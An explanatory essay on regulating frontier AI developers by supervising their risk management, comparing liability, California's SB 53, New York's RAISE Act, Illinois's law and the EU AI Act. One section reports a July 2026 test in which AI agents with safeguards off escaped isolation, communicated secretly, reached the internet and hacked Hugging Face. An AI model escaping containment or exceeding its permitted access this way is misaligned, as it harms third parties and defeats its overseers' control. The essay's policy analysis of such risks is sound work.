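# Supervising the quality of AI risk management instead of penalizing individual failures

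## Why regulators might judge how risk is managed instead of punishing failures

In supervision of risk management, officials examine how well a company finds and controls the dangers of its work, and press it to improve before anyone is harmed. US bank examiners do this when they grade a bank's management under the CAMELS rating system. Regulators of food and chemical plants do something similar when they make firms write and follow safety plans. Several researchers now propose the same approach for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Early AI laws such as the European Union's AI Act already contain duties of this kind. The familiar alternative is for the state to leave a company to its own judgement, then fine it or let victims sue it when something goes wrong.

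Marlow, an invented frontier developer, is about to release a model that gives skilled help with biology. It has published a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In it, Marlow promises that a team will test whether the model could help someone make a weapon before the model is released. If the government only penalizes failures, it does nothing at this point. A year later, a user gets past the model's safeguards and people get hurt. Investigators find that the testers had two days for work that needed three weeks, and Marlow pays a large fine.

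Under supervision, an official would act before the release. She reads the framework, asks for the test logs, and interviews the testers without their managers in the room. She learns about the two days, and that the testers report to the executive whose bonus depends on the release date. She tells Marlow to repeat the tests and change the reporting line.

The facts about Marlow are the same in both stories, but an official learns them at different times and has to judge different things. She must show that harm occurred and that Marlow caused it before she can impose the fine. She can demand the repeat tests only if she decides, without an injury as evidence, that two days was too short, and Marlow may well disagree.

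### Four kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which officials intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment a firm installs or the steps it follows. Performance-based rules set a result the firm must reach or a level of harm it must not exceed. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage. It requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan controls and follow the plan, without prescribing the controls or setting a limit on harm. Liability after harm is a fourth kind. For Marlow, the four might look like this.

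| Kind of rule | What officials fix in advance | What Marlow might face |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technology | The method | An order to run one particular filter on every biology question |
| Performance limit | A measurable result | A ban on release if the model answers more than a set share of hazardous test questions |
| Management-based rule | The duty to analyse, plan and follow through | A duty to work out how people could misuse the model, choose safeguards, name who can stop a release, and keep records |
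| Liability after harm | Only the duty not to cause harm | A fine or damages after an incident |

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* comes from a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one component of a danger or the whole danger. A management-based rule requires means aimed at the whole. In a presentation of the framework, Coglianese classified liability and general duties ("Avoid a transportation accident") as ends aimed at the whole. Management-based rules and liability are therefore similar in that both leave Marlow to choose its own safeguards. Regulators can also combine the types. For example, the US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to write safety plans and also tests their meat for *Salmonella*.

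### When rules about management fit

A performance limit is the natural choice when officials can measure the harm cheaply, because each firm can then find its own least costly way to stay under the limit. Prescribing a technology suits an industry whose firms are similar and change slowly, since officials can find one good method and require every firm to use it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules are best justified when the regulator cannot cheaply measure the outcome and firms either differ or keep changing their methods.

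Meat inspection shows why regulators might judge how a company manages risk. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but a plant must sometimes ship its meat before the results come back. Plants also process food in different ways. The 1996 rules therefore required each plant to find the points in its own process where it could control contamination, set limits at those points, and record whether it kept to them.

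Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think AI fits the same description, mainly because AI systems vary so much. A film recommender, a cancer-screening tool and a self-driving car can fail in quite different ways, and no single design rule would cover them all. That argument is about AI in general, and it is somewhat weaker when a regulator oversees only a handful of companies with similar products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten such firms in the United States.

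A better reason to judge how developers manage risk is that AI technology changes over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Californian bill of 2024 that would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on the expectation that the next dangerous models would be bigger. The governor vetoed it. Soon afterwards OpenAI released o1, which improved through a different training method and longer computation before each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Within weeks, a rule based on one technical property no longer captured the kind of model it was aimed at. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that regulators should often look at a developer's procedures and activities as a whole, including things that no test of a model would detect, such as whether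 an insider could sabotage a critical safety system.

Regulators would also struggle to measure outcomes, at least for the worst harms. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese points out that a performance standard needs an outcome that officials can define and monitor, and that "safe" is not yet one, because officials would first have to decide how safe is safe enough.

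Management-based rules may still not work. Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of these rules as potential, because officials still have to get firms to plan with the public's interests in mind and then carry out those plans. They also acknowledge that people disagree about what good management is. Even if an industry meets both conditions, its regulator may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one.

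### What penalties do well and badly

The economic case for penalties begins with the fact that Marlow knows far more about its models than any official does. A penalty puts that knowledge to use without requiring officials to acquire it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

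Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into a short model. A firm spends *x* on care, and its chance of causing an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. The accident does harm *h*. The socially best level of spending minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm that is certain to pay for all the harm has this same expected cost, so it chooses the right amount of care on its own. But if the firm owns only *y* and victims sue with probability *q*, it minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)* instead. It then takes too little care whenever *q* is below one or the harm exceeds its assets.

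The shortfall can be very large. Say that Marlow owns $10 billion, could cause $200 billion of harm, and has an even chance of escaping liability because nobody can trace the harm to its model. Careful management would cut its yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%. That reduction is worth $3 billion a year to society (1.5% of $200 billion). But Marlow expects to lose only $5 billion per catastrophe (half of $10 billion), so the same reduction is worth $75 million a year to Marlow. If careful management costs $500 million a year, Marlow does better financially by staying careless. This calculation leaves out Marlow's reputation and the consciences of its staff, which would narrow the gap, but they would have to be worth $425 million a year to Marlow to close it.

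Bigger fines solve only part of this problem. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, gives the standard remedy for harm that victims cannot always trace, which is to raise the damages, doubling them if half of all culprits escape. But this has no effect on a company that already cannot pay the original damages. Inability to pay matters less for a subsidiary of Google, whose parent could pay a great deal, than for a start-up, although Shavell notes that even large firms can often do more harm than they could pay for.

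Regulation also has a weakness in the model, because the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is and so sets one standard, suited to the average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Shavell finds that it is generally best to use regulation and liability together, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need and liability leading the riskier firms to take extra care. The exception is when firms have so little to lose, or are so unlikely to be sued, that liability leads none of them to go beyond the standard. Marlow is close to this exception under the invented figures.

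Shavell's model, though, assumes a regulator who knows little and treats all firms alike. It does not include an official who reads Marlow's own risk analysis and questions the people who wrote it. Such an official is appealing because she might use the firm's knowledge, as liability does, while applying pressure that does not depend on what the firm could pay after causing harm. Whether she can acquire that knowledge is an empirical question.

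Penalties have a cost advantage over supervision because courts spend money only after harm, whereas examiners draw salaries every year. The National Academies' *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* includes the argument that lawsuits suit very improbable events for this reason. That argument is good for products like lawnmowers, but much weaker where the improbable event costs $200 billion and only a few firms could cause it. Making a careless Marlow careful would gain society $2.5 billion a year after the cost of the extra care, so a team of examiners costing $20 million a year would be worth its cost even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success.

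### What a clean record reveals

Watching results is a poor substitute for judging how a company manages risk, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be only very weak evidence that Marlow manages risk well.

Suppose the regulator knows that a developer is either careful, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, or careless, with a 2% chance, and she begins with even odds. A careful developer gets through ten years cleanly with probability 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%. A careless one does so with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a developer with a clean decade is careful:

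0.951 / (0.951 + 0.817) ≈ 54%

After ten years without a catastrophe, the regulator's confidence that the developer is careful has risen only four points, from 50% to 54%. Reaching 90% would take about 145 such years, and the developer's level of care would have to stay the same throughout. A catastrophe in a given year would tell her more, raising the chance that the developer is careless from 50% to 80%, but only after the harm had happened. More than four in five careless developers would finish the decade without paying a penalty.

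This result depends on catastrophes being rare. If careless developers had a 20% yearly chance of catastrophe, a clean decade would raise the regulator's confidence that a developer was careful to about 90%, and she could reasonably rely on the record. Pooling records across developers also helps a little. From ten developers with ten clean years each, she could learn a fair amount about the industry if all ten were alike, but she couldn't learn which of them to worry about.

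Regulators can learn more from near misses and minor incidents than from catastrophes because there are more of them. Suppose a careful developer averages two near misses a year, such as a safeguard that a user bypassed harmlessly or a failed test that somebody caught the night before release, and a careless developer averages eight, the same four-to-one ratio as for catastrophes. If these events occur independently, a developer with three of them in a single year has about an 86% probability of being careful, so the regulator learns far more from that year than from a decade without a large incident.

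This works only if the small incidents share causes with the large ones and somebody reports them. A company may be excellent at preventing embarrassing chatbot replies and poor at guarding its most dangerous models. A regulator that fines developers for each near miss gives them a reason to stop looking for near misses. Coglianese and Crum point to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which takes anonymous reports from anyone who sees a pilot behaving dangerously, and they suggest a central, mandatory reporting system for AI. Even then, three reports in a year could come from a careful developer or from one that has stopped looking. To tell which, the regulator has to find out how the developer searches for its own mistakes, which means judging how it manages risk.

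### Whether process is easier to fake than results

Critics argue that dead patients and emptied bank accounts are hard to hide, while a consultant can write a risk assessment in an afternoon, even for a company that exists only on paper. They say that if regulators reward good process, firms will just supply documents. Supporters of management-based rules concede the danger. Coglianese and Crum warn of firms that "go through the motions", and Coglianese worries that required assessments may become mere paperwork even at firms that began in earnest.

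A firm may also avoid looking for risks if it would have to fix what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company with a 10% chance of discovering, through planning, a change that would save it $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so it goes ahead if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that it discovers a safeguard that benefits only the public, and officials would make it spend $2 million on that safeguard, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the company stops planning. Marlow might likewise choose not to run a test because it could fail it. Officials who only make firms carry out their plans can therefore end up with fewer plans, and Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases officials must enforce the planning as well.

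The reply is right that paperwork proves little, but it is less persuasive as a case for penalties. Under the negligence rule, which Shavell describes as the dominant form of liability, an injurer pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. The court therefore also has to judge the company's process, after the event and partly from the company's own documents. Strict liability does judge by results, since the injurer pays however careful it was. But the company may not have enough assets to pay, and the harm may be hard to trace to it. Nobody can fake the result when the harm is a rare catastrophe, but such a result hardly ever occurs.

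The objection does show that a regulator cannot do this job by collecting forms. This is why there is interest in supervision, which means continuing oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and use discretion in acting on it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says this involves reading internal documents, observing meetings, interviewing employees at every level, and then choosing a response, such as informal advice, a required change or a delayed launch.

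*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that draws on banking and nuclear power, argues that supervision of a company's risk management should be harder to game. The more predictable a reporting requirement is, the more easily a company can satisfy it while ignoring its purpose, but no company can fully prepare for an official who may ask for anything. Bank supervisors start with how the firm identifies and manages risk, then examine the underlying data when an answer looks wrong. The essay suggests that supervisors of an AI developer could similarly try to reproduce a surprising safety test result.

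This makes faking harder without ruling it out. Supervisors still depend heavily on the company to select and organise what they see, and executives can always talk in private. Discretion also creates problems that a fixed fine does not, including arbitrary decisions and officials who become too deferential to the firms they oversee. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the post, Wills accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion.

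Rare failures make it hard to judge supervisors as well as the companies they supervise. Safety+Health's *Clarity of design can boost effectiveness of safety regs in high-hazard industries* reports the National Academies committee's view that the effect of safety rules is hard to gauge when they are meant to prevent statistically rare catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that an AI supervisor was effective. Evidence on whether this approach works has to come mostly from industries where failures happen often enough to be counted.

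## What AI regulators can demand, judge and punish

The official who made Marlow repeat its tests used two powers, one to demand evidence that the company had not published and the other to order a change because she judged its process inadequate. California and New York have given their officials limited power to demand such evidence and almost no power to order such changes. The European Union has given the European Commission both powers, but the Commission has been able to use them only since August 2026.

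### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on large frontier developers. The California Department of Technology's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, defines these as companies that train a frontier model and, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

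Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model.

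Most of this material goes to the public, and no official has to approve it. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two things the public does not see: reports of serious incidents and quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries if it tells the office in writing.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a developer can be fined if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation.

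A poor framework is not on that list. The Attorney General could sue over a framework that omitted cybersecurity, since it would not be "compliant". But the law only requires a developer to describe how it approaches each topic, and a clear description of a weak approach seems to be enough. Marlow promised to test its biology model before release, and two days of testing keeps that promise. If it had promised three weeks and still tested for only two days, it could owe $1 million.

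Marlow is therefore legally safer if it promises less. It could also cut a three-week promise to two days, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change. Publication still helps somewhat, because researchers and journalists can compare Marlow's framework with its rivals' and embarrass the company. The fine adds little to that pressure. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, while careful management would cost Marlow $500 million a year in the earlier example.

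### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, which brought the law closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists the same ten topics as California's law, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them, which makes it slightly easier for the Attorney General to challenge a vague framework. The grounds for a fine are also the same. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

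The main difference is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the department has 1,390 staff and a budget of about $361 million, and regulates more than 3,000 banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Some of its staff already judge how well banks manage risk, so New York would be a natural state to start supervising AI developers in the same way.

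The office is still very small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that it got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, it is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and it opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November. A week later, the Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law. That unit was also still hiring.

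Under the amended act, the department assesses each large developer's share of the new office's costs. Government Technology reported that the office would "assess" large developers, which could be misread as examining them. The office must review incident reports and, from 2028, publish a yearly report. It receives the same confidential summaries about internal use as California's office does, but a developer who wants a different schedule needs the new office's agreement. The act contains no express power to enter a company, question its staff, or order it to improve a framework.

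The act resembles a licensing law in one respect, which is that no large frontier developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs.

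The office might gain more power through its own rules. The New York State Senate text lets it consider further reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after an incident and to send frameworks to the office. Those requirements concern what officials may see, whereas a rule that required developers to have better frameworks would go further, and developers would probably challenge it in court. According to Spangler, the governor has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". An order to install a particular device would be a technology-based rule, not a judgement about management.

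### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's law, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits.

How much this adds depends on what the auditor has to decide. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a similar audit in OpenAI's proposed federal law, which draws on all three state laws. She points out that the audit would test whether a developer complied with its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its trade-secret redactions were justified. An auditor with that task could find Marlow's test logs and still not object to two days. Khan suggests that developers also file a confidential, unredacted version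 of the report with a regulator, who could then check for omissions.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's law differs because it mainly requires providers to manage the risk, not just to describe how they do it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

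A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the Commission's voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code writes a framework, which must include criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, and commits not to go ahead with a model that fails them. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of finalising the framework. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it meets the duties in some other adequate way.

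The Commission can demand further documents and evaluate the model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk, and it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. So the Commission could conclude that Marlow's safeguards were too weak even if Marlow had kept every promise in its framework. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure.

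| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the framework | The public | The public; the office can require a copy by rule | The AI Office, unredacted, if the company signed the code |
| Other non-public evidence | Summaries on internal use, incident reports | The same | Model reports, any documents it requests, access to the model |
| Can officials find risk management inadequate? | Only if a required document is missing, incomplete, false or disobeyed | The same | Yes |
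| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

If Marlow had $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. That is more than the $500 million a year it saves by being careless, but the fine alone would make care worthwhile only if Marlow saw a greater than 83% chance each year of paying it in full. Marlow would probably worry more about the regulator's power to keep a model off the European market.

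### The July 2026 intrusion

An incident in July 2026 has brought both approaches into use at once. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased internal research model. The safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking were off for the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

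California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state is seeking a penalty after the fact, but a court that considers whether the attack was foreseeable will have to examine how OpenAI prepared the test, much as a supervisor would have done beforehand.

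By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts this kind of research. If they are right, the Commission can examine the models OpenAI sells but not the kind of test in which the intrusion began.

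The Commission's questions are the ones a supervisor would ask, but they also came after the failure. An official who visited OpenAI in June might have asked how the company isolated its agents and received a confident answer, since OpenAI did not know about the gap either. She would have had a better chance of finding the problem if she had asked what would limit the damage if the isolation failed while the safeguards were off. An official can notice that there is no second barrier without knowing where the gap is.

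Under New York's law, a developer might not have to report an intrusion like this one. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that open a hidden channel during a hacking test qualify.

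California's legislators made a similar choice. The analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This saves developers from reporting trivial events, but it also excludes many of the near misses that a regulator could learn most from. The EU's code is better in this respect because it has signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within days, even if nobody is hurt.

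### Proposals for fuller supervision

Wills wants officials to have both powers before an incident. His proposed law would prohibit developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to continuing supervision. New York already has a prohibition like this, but developers can meet its condition by filing their contact details.

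The two powers depend on each other, because supervisors can't fix the problems they see without the power to intervene, and they would be guessing if they halted a release without seeing the evidence. Wills expects supervisors to start gently, by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could go as far as revoking a licence. He thinks this suits a technology whose worst risks are still speculative, because the government can build expertise now without imposing rigid rules that may turn out to be wrong.

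Supervisors could also work continuously, with staff each assigned to a single company, as they do at the largest US banks and at nuclear plants. Developers now do most of their safety testing around model releases. July's agents were mostly copies of a model that OpenAI had not released, so an examiner who came only for releases would have had no reason to be there. Continuous supervision is expensive, but there are few companies to cover. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five to ten AI developers would total 75 to 200 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $19 million to $50 million a year, which the government could recover through fees on the developers, as New York plans to do for its much smaller office.

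Deciding which companies to cover is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative threshold. They oppose thresholds based on computing power partly because someone has to decide whether to count the computation that generates artificial training data, or a training run that failed and restarted. New York's act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but leaves other such questions open. They argue that basing coverage on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

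They also argue that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might fail to guard a secret about how to build powerful systems, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its releases. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example a capable agent that lacks sensitive biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked in 2025 whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large one, and the July intrusion makes that question look less theoretical.

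California and New York have partly adopted this approach, since their revenue threshold applies to the company. But the framework they require covers only the company's frontier models, so a small and capable model from a large developer could still fall outside it. A spending threshold would miss a company that reaches the frontier cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to change the threshold, but they expect this to happen less often than with one based on computing power, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology does.

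In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes stricter oversight of the leading companies. His proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators inside the labs would resemble supervisors in Wills's sense. The waiting period, by contrast, is a fixed rule that would apply equally to careful and careless developers.

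Unlike some companies' proposals, Amodei's plan would let the government act on a bad result. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would make developers submit models to a federal evaluator before release, but the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would have almost no effect. Amodei's plan would apply to his own company and its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That is a reason to examine who would gain from each provision, but it does not show that the provisions are bad.

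### Objections to giving officials this much discretion

An official who can delay a product because she finds the company's risk management process inadequate might treat two similar companies differently, or punish one that criticised her agency. Wills accepts that this discretion is in tension with the rule of law. Companies share sensitive material only if officials keep it confidential, which makes the problem worse because outsiders then cannot see whether the officials were fair.

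Khan points to a partial remedy in US administrative law. An agency that changes a binding rule normally has to publish the proposal, take comments and give reasons, and she criticises OpenAI's plan for leaving this out. That procedure controls general rules better than single decisions, such as one about Marlow. For single decisions, legislators could require written reasons and allow a quick appeal. Marlow should not be free to release the model while the appeal is pending, because that would make the order to repeat the tests pointless.

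Companies also complain that they cannot know in advance what a supervisor will accept. This is a real problem, particularly for a firm planning an expensive training run, but written rules can be just as unclear. Khan recalls that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A company with a supervisor can at least ask her. Marlow could have shown her its test plan a month before the release and learned that two days was too short.

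Security may be the hardest objection to answer. A government office that holds details of every leading developer's models and their weaknesses is an attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive material on the company's premises and never taking away a copy of a model. New York's act requires the office to let only authorised staff read reports on internal use. Narayan, by contrast, proposes sending confidential safety reports to more people, through a platform that state financial regulators already use. Each additional state that receives the reports makes it more likely that somebody will spot a pattern, but also gives intruders another place to steal them from. A sensible approach would be to share the lessons of an incident widely and the technical details with very few people.

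Wills also worries that supervisors will keep taking on new subjects until they neglect the worst risks, and that they cannot match industry salaries. He suggests that able people will accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Some will, but an office that needs 15 of them for each developer cannot count on finding enough, so a legislature that wants supervision should expect to pay well above the normal government scale.

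### Incident reports and candour

An incident report is most useful to a supervisor as a reason to ask more questions. Suppose Marlow reports that an agent reached the internet during a test. The supervisor would check Marlow's last summary of internal risks to see whether the company had considered this. She would ask who noticed the problem and how long it took, since a fault that Marlow's own monitoring caught within minutes suggests better management than one a stranger found after a week. Then she could ask the other developers whether the same thing could happen to them.

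American officials can do only the first part of this. New York requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, and California requires a report within 15 days. New York's office must review the reports it receives, but it would have to make a rule before it could require more information after an incident. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027. The whole industry can learn about a type of failure from such a summary, though the public won't be able to see which developer has the most incidents.

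All of this depends on developers reporting honestly, and fines could discourage them. In both states, a developer commits a violation by hiding an incident or breaking its framework, not merely by having an incident. But an incident will often show that the developer did break its framework, so reporting it honestly can mean admitting a violation.

Suppose Marlow discovers an incident of this kind in New York, and assume that every fine is the maximum. If Marlow reports it, it pays $1 million for breaking its framework. If it stays silent and is found out, it also pays $3 million for failing to report, which is a second violation, so the total is $4 million. Silence is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. In California, where each violation costs $1 million, silence is cheaper on average if that chance is below 50%.

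Lawsuits can change this calculation. Suppose victims would win $50 million if they learned of the incident. If a report were certain to reach them, reporting would cost Marlow $51 million, while the expected cost of silence would be $54 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, so Marlow would do better to stay silent unless discovery was more than 94% likely. If a confidential report had a one-in-five chance of leading to the lawsuit, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $11 million, and Marlow would do better to report whenever discovery was more than about 20% likely.

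Confidentiality may do more to encourage candour than a larger fine for failing to report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to CalMatters, and so does New York. But New York's protection is weaker because its office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits. Staying silent is also riskier for developers when their employees speak up. According to ZwillGen, California forbids developers to stop covered employees from disclosing dangers or violations, though the law's final version no longer protects contractors.

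These figures show developers' incentives, not how they behave. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and unreported incidents would be hard to count. The difficult cases are failures that only the developer knows about. The July intrusion is therefore a poor test, because the victim was another company and OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep it secret.

US pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly waive a developer's fine for breaking its framework if the developer reports promptly and nobody was seriously hurt, and keep a heavy fine for concealment. A careless developer might then report one failure after another without ever being fined, but a supervisor could order it to change how it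 works. New York's office has no power to order such changes. If it thinks a reported failure needs a response, its main option is to send the report to the Attorney General.

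## Whether required risk management has reduced harm in other industries

New laws in California, New York and the EU require AI developers to plan for severe risks, but it is too early to tell whether the plans prevent harm. Factories, food plants and oil platforms have worked under similar rules since the 1990s, and their failures are common enough for researchers to count. Most studies find that harm fell after the rules took effect. The better-designed studies estimate that the rules reduced harm by roughly a tenth to a quarter, and suggest that the effect depends on whether officials can check what firms tell them.

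### Pollution-prevention plans

In the early 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and plan ways of using less. Massachusetts, for example, required a plan but did not force the factory to carry it out. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared just over 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. She looked at how much each factory's toxic releases changed, so that factories that were cleaner to begin with would not distort the result. The factories that had to plan cut their releases more than the others did, and they were more likely to reduce waste at its source.

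Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, estimate the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds per factory. The effect was clearest in the first six years after a state adopted its law and hard to detect later, possibly because factories make the cheap reductions first, such as reusing a solvent, and then have fewer left.

The factories measured these releases themselves, and they had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. A factory whose use fell just below that amount could stop reporting, and its releases would seem to have disappeared. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research that the US Environmental Protection Agency funded, estimates that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same share of Bennear's 60,000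 pounds were not real, 36,000 pounds would remain, which is still a real improvement. But the reports would be a poor guide for a regulator deciding which factories to visit, because sorting factories into four groups by their reported releases could give the wrong answer 45% of the time.

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, studied a wider range of state programmes, from free technical advice to penalties for failing to report. She followed 7,157 factories that reported throughout 1988 to 2003, so factories dropping out of the records could not make the fall in pollution look larger. Average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted a programme. But pollution was also falling for other reasons, and once she allowed for nationwide trends and differences between factories, the programmes accounted for a fall of only about 12%. The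 average factory in her records released about 252,000 pounds a year, so Bennear's 60,000 pounds would be about a quarter of that.

Releases fell by 24% in states that acted early and by 5% in states that acted late. The drop in late states may have been smaller because good ideas had already spread across state borders. Free advice and training worked best. Penalties for failing to report did little, except with substances that officials could easily monitor. Bui argues that this is because officials usually could not verify a factory's own figures. California's and New York's fines for hiding an AI incident may have the same weakness.

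Inspections also seem to matter when a programme is voluntary. Coglianese and Nash describe an EPA programme, begun in 1998, in which about 300 metal-finishing firms agreed to better management and ambitious targets. The firms polluted less, but Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements came before the programme started. By contrast, the water in Boston's Charles River improved significantly when the EPA set out to clean it up. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson attributed much of the improvement to the inspections and enforcement that followed.

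### Food-safety plans

The American meat rules of 1996 use a method called HACCP, short for hazard analysis and critical control points. Before the rules took effect, the Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* on about 20% of the chicken carcasses it tested. In 1998, the first year in which the largest plants had to comply, the share was about 11%, but by 2005 it had risen to about 16%. The department then announced that it would test poor performers more often and publish plants' results, and by 2009 the share had fallen to about 7%.

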